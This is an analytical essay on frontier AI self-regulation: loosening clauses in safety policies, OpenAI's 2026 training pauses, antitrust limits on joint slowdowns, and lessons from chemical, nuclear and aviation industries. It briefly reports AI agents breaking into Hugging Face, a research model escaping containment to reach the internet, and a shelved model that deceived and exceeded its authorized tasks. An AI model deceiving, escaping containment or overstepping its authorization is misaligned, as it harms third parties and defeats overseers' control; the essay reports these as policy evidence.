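In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision as evidence. The signatories included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. They can't all want the same remedy, but they evidently agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is better than it deserves.

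Anthropic's actions later in the year are evidence against that view. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and promised outside evaluators lasting access, though it was not obliged to do either. However, outsiders can't count on such choices in advance, and Anthropic's policy changes quickly. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions since February.

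The new policy also makes evidence about competitors more valuable. Anthropic can promise to match careful rivals only if it can find out whether they are careful, and mutual testing is one way to do that. If nobody collects that evidence, two careful companies could each conclude that it has no duty to wait.

### Measuring risk against a competitor's

Other companies' safeguards, like Anthropic's, may depend on what their rivals do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined 13 safety frameworks and found that at least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a competitor already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company may decide that it can relax its own without adding much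 risk.

The clauses that let AI companies loosen their safety restrictions in response to other developers have grown broader. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider loosening its restrictions whenever another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

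The reasoning is sensible for a single decision, since a company achieves little by refusing to help a terrorist who can get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues point out that this assumes the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. The reasoning doesn't work for accidents that become more common as more people use a product, such as bad medical advice. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

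A company also has to judge a competitor's model correctly. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't be certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knew far more about Opus 4 than about any OpenAI model. A company can easily overlook a rival's safeguards because companies keep some of them secret, and if it wants to launch soon, it has a motive not to look very hard.

Even with perfect information, the clauses can lower standards one step at a time. For example, three companies, A, B and C, might each start with one unit of risk. C then launches a model with weak safeguards, and each company in turn relaxes its own safeguards by a seemingly small amount.

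| Step | A | B | C | Total risk | Increase from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |
| C launches a weakly protected model | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| A relaxes its safeguards | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 17% |
| B relaxes its safeguards | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14% |
| C relaxes its safeguards further | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12.5% |

After C's launch, no single decision raises the total risk by more than 17%, but the three later decisions together raise it by half. Each increase also looks smaller than the one before because it is compared with a larger total. If companies accept any increase up to a fraction *f*, *n* increases of that size multiply the risk by (1 + *f*)ⁿ. At 10% each, eight increases more than double it.

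OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would limit the damage. In the table, A and B never become as risky as C. But C can lower that limit at any time by weakening its own protections, so the least careful company ends up setting the standard for the others. Williams and colleagues remark that it's hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

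Companies could avoid most of this by measuring marginal risk against a fixed date, such as the models available in 2023, an alternative Williams and colleagues describe. A and B would then have to count C's launch and each other's changes as part of the increase, and would soon reach the limit on added risk. But a careful company might have to keep an expensive safeguard long after it had stopped protecting anyone. That drawback may be worth accepting for weapons and loss of control, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

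### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI's two pauses in the late summer of 2026 are the best evidence that competition does not always override voluntary restraint. On 18 August, more than five weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

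During the second pause, news came out that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

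OpenAI did all this without waiting for Anthropic or Google to do the same. In a pure race to the bottom, a company wouldn't stop its most valuable work while its closest competitors carried on. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The pauses show that a company will give up a few weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei has said researchers could use well.

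Competition may explain why OpenAI shelved the model better than it explains the pauses. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI might have held it back for that reason, as a carmaker would hold back a car with faulty brakes. This is a benefit of competition, but it covers only the dangers that customers experience themselves. For example, a customer who uses a model to fix software loses nothing if the same model would also help a stranger make a weapon.

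Incidents are the best explanation for the pauses. The September pause directly followed a containment failure that seems to have been much less serious than the July attack. OpenAI had probably become more cautious after seeing what its agents could do. If so, that caution had lasted about two months, and nobody yet knows whether it will last through a year without an accident.

Legal exposure is harder to separate from the incidents, because each incident adds to it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit came after both pauses, so it can't have caused them, but OpenAI's lawyers could see the risk of a suit well before November. After July, the company would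 have struggled to convince a court that a second escape was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about companies that remove a safeguard, since having installed it shows that they knew of the risk.

One change at OpenAI allows a rough comparison of the effects of public criticism and an accident. In early July the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff used it widely, because outside testing had finished only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. By November OpenAI required a review before a model could move from research to staff use. The break-in at Hugging Face happened within days of the recommendation and probably did more to persuade OpenAI than the institute's C grade did.

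## How competition law limits cooperation on safety

A company that won't slow down alone might do so if its rivals agreed to slow down too, but in the United States that agreement could be illegal. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop cartels, in which rivals agree not to compete so that they can charge more or spend less. A safety agreement can look like a cartel. Suppose two AI companies each plan to spend $2 billion this year on replacing their best model. If they agree to wait a year, both keep their customers and postpone the expense, whether their motive was safety or money. A court can't easily tell which motive they had, because they would say it was safety either way.

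### The American rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that holds back a model on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't violate this section because it has made no agreement.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means condemning them without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

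Joint standards and exchanges of information usually come under the rule of reason. An exchange is more suspect if it covers prices or release dates, because rivals who know each other's plans can avoid competing without agreeing to. A standard is more suspect if it keeps a competitor out of the market.

Benefits count in an agreement's favor only if they are benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and unsafe designs. The Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An AI company that defended an agreement by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would make much the same argument. It would do better to argue that the agreement gives buyers better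 products or more information about them.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times its losses.

### From publishing a test to agreeing on a delay

Publishing a test carries almost no legal risk, because the company makes no agreement and its rivals learn only what the public learns. An enforcer would need to show that the publication also did something else, such as invite rivals to slow down. Such an invitation adds a little risk even if no rival accepts it. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war, and the FTC didn't need to show that the rival had accepted. Asking the government to slow everyone down is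 much safer, since the law protects lobbying even when rivals do it together.

When two companies test each other's released models, a competition authority could allege that they used the tests to learn each other's plans. That would be hard to prove for models that any customer can study. An agreement to keep quiet about each other's faults would be more serious, because it would deprive buyers of the information that makes companies compete on safety. The companies would argue in their defense that testing improves their products and that published comparisons help customers choose. Felstead thinks this kind of testing is unlikely to raise serious concerns.

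Testing unreleased models carries more legal risk, because a tester may work out what a rival will sell and when. The companies could reduce that risk by keeping the testers away from staff who plan products, or by giving the models to a neutral evaluator.

A common release standard could harm competition by excluding other companies. In 1980, makers of steel conduit (pipe that protects electrical wiring) recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later let a verdict against one of the steel companies stand, even though the association's standard was supposedly about safety. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI set a threshold that a competitor could meet only at great expense, the competitor could make a similar complaint. The authority's best defense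 would be good evidence for the threshold and a fair process in which outsiders could object to it.

A standard can also harm competition if companies agree not to exceed it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, which had been sharing patents on pollution controls. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and had delayed installing it. The carmakers settled without admitting this. An agreement among AI companies to do no more testing than a standard requires could have the same effect. Companies should be free to exceed the standard and to advertise that they do, or it could stop them from competing to be safer.

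An agreement to delay or limit development is the riskiest form of cooperation, because an enforcer could call it a restriction of output and ask the court to condemn it *per se*. Felstead examines a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause whenever a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause:

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
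- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when any developer's model fails, the arrangement still works much like a joint restriction. An independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

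The companies could cite a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on how many football games colleges could televise. The Court reasoned that sports can't exist without some agreements between competitors, but it still struck down the limit. AI companies would also have a weaker argument for the rule of reason, since they have sold many models without agreeing on a pause. A judge might be reluctant to punish companies for preventing a disaster, but a careful lawyer wouldn't advise a client to rely on that.

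OpenAI has made a promise that could raise this problem. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with that rival and start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead thinks a court might then treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output, although the promise is too vague to judge in advance.

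### How much does the law really deter?

Antitrust law might discourage cooperation even if most of it is legal. Felstead doubts that legitimate safety work would violate the law and expects most of it to survive the rule of reason. But companies may decide that defending a lawsuit would cost them more than the work is worth. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests.

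Suppose that testing each other's unreleased models would be worth $20 million to each company. A company's lawyers see only a 2% chance of losing a lawsuit over it, but the plaintiff's losses would be $500 million. Tripled, that is $1.5 billion, so the expected damages are $30 million and the company stays out. If the law allowed only single damages, they would be $10 million and it would take part. In general, a company gains from cooperating if

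*B* > *pmD* + *F*,

where *B* is its benefit, *p* the chance of losing, *D* the plaintiff's losses, *m* the multiplier (three or one), and *F* the expected legal fees. *B* leaves out the benefit to everyone else. If the tests also spared the public $200 million of harm, the company would still stay out.

The evidence that competition law has actually limited safety testing between AI companies is weak. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models because of antitrust worries. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated the point but cited Felstead's article for it, so it isn't independent evidence. The companies' wish to protect trade secrets explains the limit at least as well.

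Antitrust worries also didn't stop rivals from cooperating when their revenue was at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Sharing warnings about dangerous behavior shouldn't be much harder to defend in court. Antitrust law is a better excuse for not agreeing on a pause. A contributor to Lawfare considers a pause perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

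### Letters, guidelines and exemptions

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department restarted these reviews on 8 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division's Business Review Letters* (2026). The reviews are well suited to a specific testing agreement. But the department can change its mind, and a letter doesn't stop the FTC, a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

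General guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC issued such guidelines in 2000, with "safety zones" for cooperation unlikely to do harm, but withdrew them in December 2024. One reason they gave was that the guidelines risked creating safe harbors with no basis in the antitrust statutes, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for advice on a replacement. In the meantime they told businesses to consult the statutes and case law, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

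The venture capital firm a16z (2026) has asked for safe harbors that cover AI evaluation, but wants exchanges about future prices, output and innovation to remain "highly suspect". This would protect mutual testing but leave an agreement between companies to slow development open to legal challenge. As an investor in start-ups, a16z has an interest in keeping the leading companies from coordinating, but the distinction is sensible. State attorneys general oppose any fixed safe harbors for information sharing, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*.

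The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to joint research and standards bodies. Courts must judge qualifying work under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a joint research venture owe only single damages if they lose an antitrust suit. However, the act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead proposes extending it to temporary restrictions that are demonstrably linked to a specific danger and open to review.

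The act would also give the Standards Authority only limited protection. A standards body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. Even then, the act limits damages only for the body itself, so the competitors that help write its standards, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, could still owe triple damages.

A statutory exemption would give the strongest protection. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyberattacks for security purposes. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in July 2026 by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would similarly exempt AI companies that share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in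 the annual defense bill at an earlier stage of negotiations, but Congress doesn't appear to have enacted it. An exemption for sharing threat information would reduce the legal risk of companies warning each other, but it wouldn't allow them to agree on a delay.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements between companies to slow down. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One expert pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, guidance could do little to protect a slowdown, because agencies can't overrule the Court.

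### European law

The European Union similarly prohibits agreements between competitors, but allows those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Joint research between competitors gets automatic protection if their combined market share is no more than 25%, but generally not if they also agree to limit output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably exceed that share, so they would have to show that their agreement met the four conditions.

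In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank of cleaning fluid. AI companies could similarly share a format for reporting test results, but an agreement not to exceed the minimum safeguards would be legally risky in Europe too, and American permission wouldn't protect the companies there.

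### Permission from the government

American enforcers have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the United States should be "a giant in the AI space" but that companies must not break the rules on collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September, days after Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators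 for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals could catch up, which a cartel wouldn't want. If regulation also held back the smaller rivals, the leaders would keep their lead and save money. But restricting the smaller rivals too may be necessary for safety, because a careless company that wasn't bound by the slowdown could overtake the others.

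Encouragement from officials wouldn't be enough to protect the companies. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved of their efforts to support prices. The Supreme Court ruled that this gave them no immunity, because Congress hadn't authorized the arrangement. The White House's suggestion that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on standards among themselves would therefore do little to protect them if they agreed on when to stop training.

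The government could instead sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it organize industry for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims, and officials supervise their meetings. The Trump administration approved one in 2020 for the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. The government might be able to do the same for AI, but the president would first have to find a direct threat to national defense, and the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

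Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by passing a law that required the pause itself. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. Companies can publish tests, share many kinds of warnings and delay their own models without permission. But they probably need the government's help to bind one another to a slower pace without legal risk, so self-regulation is least able to replace law where companies would have to sacrifice the most.

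## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities and airlines have all cooperated on safety after a disaster, under different arrangements. Nuclear plants and airlines became much safer. Chemical companies that joined a voluntary program may have had fewer accidents, but they seem to have polluted at least as much as comparable companies outside it.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

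In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the whole industry, because the public hardly distinguished one chemical company from another. In American polls, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Canadian companies launched a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and in October 1989 the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made participation a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the program, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

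American members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices. One code required them to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

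King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members. They used the emissions reports that federal law required from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

Members were dirtier than non-members when the program began, and in one statistical model they improved more slowly afterwards. In a second model, which looked for changes when a company joined or left, membership made no significant difference, but this result is limited evidence because few companies did either. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members' progress could easily have credited the program for it.

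A dirty company has more to gain than a clean one from joining a self-regulation program, especially if nobody enforces the rules. Suppose that public criticism costs a clean company 4 a year and a dirty one 10, that membership halves that cost, and that annual dues are 3. The clean company stays out because it would save only 2, less than the dues, while the dirty one joins because it would save 5.

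Now suppose the association enforces a standard that would cost the dirty company 8 to meet, and the public trusts it so much that it stops criticizing members altogether. The clean company gains 1 by joining. The dirty company would save 10 but pay 11, so it stays out. In general, a company joins if

*sh* > *d* + *c*,

where *h* is what criticism costs it, *s* the share of criticism that membership removes, *d* the dues, and *c* the cost of meeting whatever the association enforces. Enforcement makes membership a reliable sign of good conduct, but the dirty company goes on polluting outside. To change that, somebody has to make staying out expensive as well. Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* similarly suggested that voluntary compliance by most companies may depend on coercing the few that won't cooperate.

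The real program also attracted large and well-known companies, which had the most reputation to lose. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Later research also found that the program had a poor record on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They looked for influences on a company's decision that shouldn't directly affect the plant they were studying. For example, pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join, but wouldn't directly change its plant in Louisiana. They found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of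 reductions.

That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no effect on pollution intensity on average, though some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7% to 9%. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that members polluted less.

The same two economists found better results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones outside the program, the estimate fell to 0.66. Members had about 1.6 accidents per 100 plants a year, so the smaller estimate is a cut of roughly 30%. According to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce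 industrial accidents?*, even the larger estimate was only weakly significant. The economists found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

They attribute the difference to companies' financial incentives. A chief executive who pays attention to safety can prevent many accidents without buying much equipment, and the company then pays less for insurance and lawsuits. But cutting pollution often requires a new production process and may bring the company no profit. An AI standards body without sanctions might likewise prevent faults that hurt a developer's own customers but do little to prevent harm to everyone else.

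The industry did reform the program. Its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to get outside certification. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. Perhaps this was because certifiers mostly checked whether a company had a management system, rather than how much it polluted.

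The program worked better at protecting companies. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major crisis, but that this damage shrank once Responsible Care began. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned workplace-safety inspections. This may have been reasonable if members had fewer accidents. Investors had less reason to trust the program, at least on pollution. King told Tuck School of Business, in *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, that scholars worry such programs may "gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". Critics have the same fear about AI companies, and there is evidence for it in the chemical industry.

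### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential inquiry called for strict federal standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence". That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said an event at any plant could affect all the others, and each license holder was "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the fullest account of what followed and considers it a surprising success.

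The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO works in 2011, when it considered INPO as a model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant, and the team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, examined how the plant trained people and corrected mistakes, and deliberately avoided using checklists.

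INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the sites that got a 1. A former executive compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

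INPO's grading may be the closest any industry has come to a race to the top, even though the public never saw the scores. Amodei's version depends on customers, recruits and the press noticing which company is safer, while INPO's needed only 26 people to notice, all of whom understood the grades and wanted to avoid being last.

The utilities also had money at stake. They insured their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see INPO's grades and charged less for better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its coverage anyway, and none ever left. INPO could therefore keep its worst members under pressure without losing them, which the chemical association couldn't do.

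INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known example of how the two worked together is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the owner didn't do enough. The NRC ordered a shutdown in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. The case impressed people in the industry with INPO's power, but more than two years of peer pressure had not fixed the plant before the NRC closed it.

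American nuclear plants did get safer. They had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Every utility also joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, which they could do in the chemical industry.

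King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, suggest three reasons why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care struggled: it had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The second reason matters for AI, where competition is fierce, but it is the most doubtful. About half of American reactors later passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that had to compete. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved, although some officials had expected it to suffer. A nuclear operator that sells at market prices loses money whenever a reactor stops, and a well-run reactor stops less often. Competition is therefore compatible with safety when unsafe plants are also unprofitable.

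The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized some of INPO's inspections as too trusting and questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of deferring to the industry for nearly twenty years while significant safety problems festered. If POGO was right, the NRC was often lax, and much of the pressure on the industry came from the threat that it might step in.

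### Aviation: incident reports, safety teams and the 737 MAX

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

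The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have sent well over a million reports of mistakes and near-misses to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before it shares anything. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish airlines and doesn't compete with them, so people have little reason to fear telling it the truth.

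AI companies could send similar reports to a neutral office. Such an office might have warned the whole industry about agents' improvised message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have to protect individual employees as well as companies, because engineers who fear being fired won't report much.

In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to reduce the risk of death on American airline flights by 80% in ten years. The members studied past crashes, estimated how many each remedy would have prevented, and agreed on which remedies to adopt. By 2008 the risk had fallen by 83%, according to the FAA. The team deserves only part of the credit, because airlines also bought better planes and the FAA made some remedies compulsory, such as equipment that warns pilots of high ground.

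Flying had been getting safer long before that. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although airlines flew 10 to 20 times as much, so the rate per flight fell by about 97% or more. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, no major American airline or regional partner had an accident with more than one death for almost 16 years.

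In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters near the city's airport in just over three years, but nobody had acted on them. Companies that share incident reports also need someone whose job is to read them and who has the power to order changes.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of a different kind of cooperation, in which a regulator lets a company's employees check the company's own work. The FAA has relied on such employees for decades because it can't hire enough experts. In 2011 the National Commission praised the practice as a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. That year Boeing, which was losing orders to a more efficient Airbus, decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new plane. It told airlines that pilots of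 the older version wouldn't need simulator training, and promised Southwest $1 million off each plane if its pilots did need it.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. It made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

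Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The US Navy had recognized the same problem much earlier. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, it separated the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule from the people who approve its design and certify its safety. As of 2011 it had not lost a submarine certified under that system.

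Like Boeing, an AI company that runs its own safety tests before a launch is checking its own product, but with less supervision. A rival's testers would at least not work for the company launching the product, though they would have other motives.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs need impartial evaluation and some outside power to discipline members. The three industries suggest that programs also need inspectors who know the work and members who are hurt by each other's accidents.

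| Condition | Responsible Care before 2002 | Nuclear power | Airlines | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people stop flying | Partly, since customers can switch |
| Informed peers inspect | No, members assessed themselves | Yes, every two years | Partly, through shared reports and joint teams | One published round, on released models |
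| Sanctions | Expulsion, which nobody used | Higher premiums, loss of insurance | Fines, groundings, lost licenses | Bad publicity and lawsuits |
| A regulator that can stop unsafe work | Partly, since many emissions were legal | Yes | Yes, though it acted late on the 737 MAX | No |

AI companies share some of the damage from an accident. The attack on Hugging Face led to calls for laws that would bind all of them. Direct competition doesn't remove this effect. Barnett and King cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares lost more than the recalling company's. But AI customers can switch companies more easily than customers of a damaged reactor could. Many of OpenAI's customers could move to Claude in an afternoon. A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to look safe, and chemical companies managed to do that without reducing their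 pollution.

Peer inspection is harder to copy. Nuclear utilities mostly served different regions and used a small number of known designs, so they revealed little by letting one another inspect their plants. The National Commission expected oil companies to worry more about their secrets and antitrust law, and both concerns are stronger for AI companies. With 26 utilities, INPO could send inspectors who had no particular stake in the plant. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inspected one another, every inspector would come from one of the company's two closest rivals. Companies in a small group can agree and notice cheating more easily, but they can also keep quiet about problems more easily.

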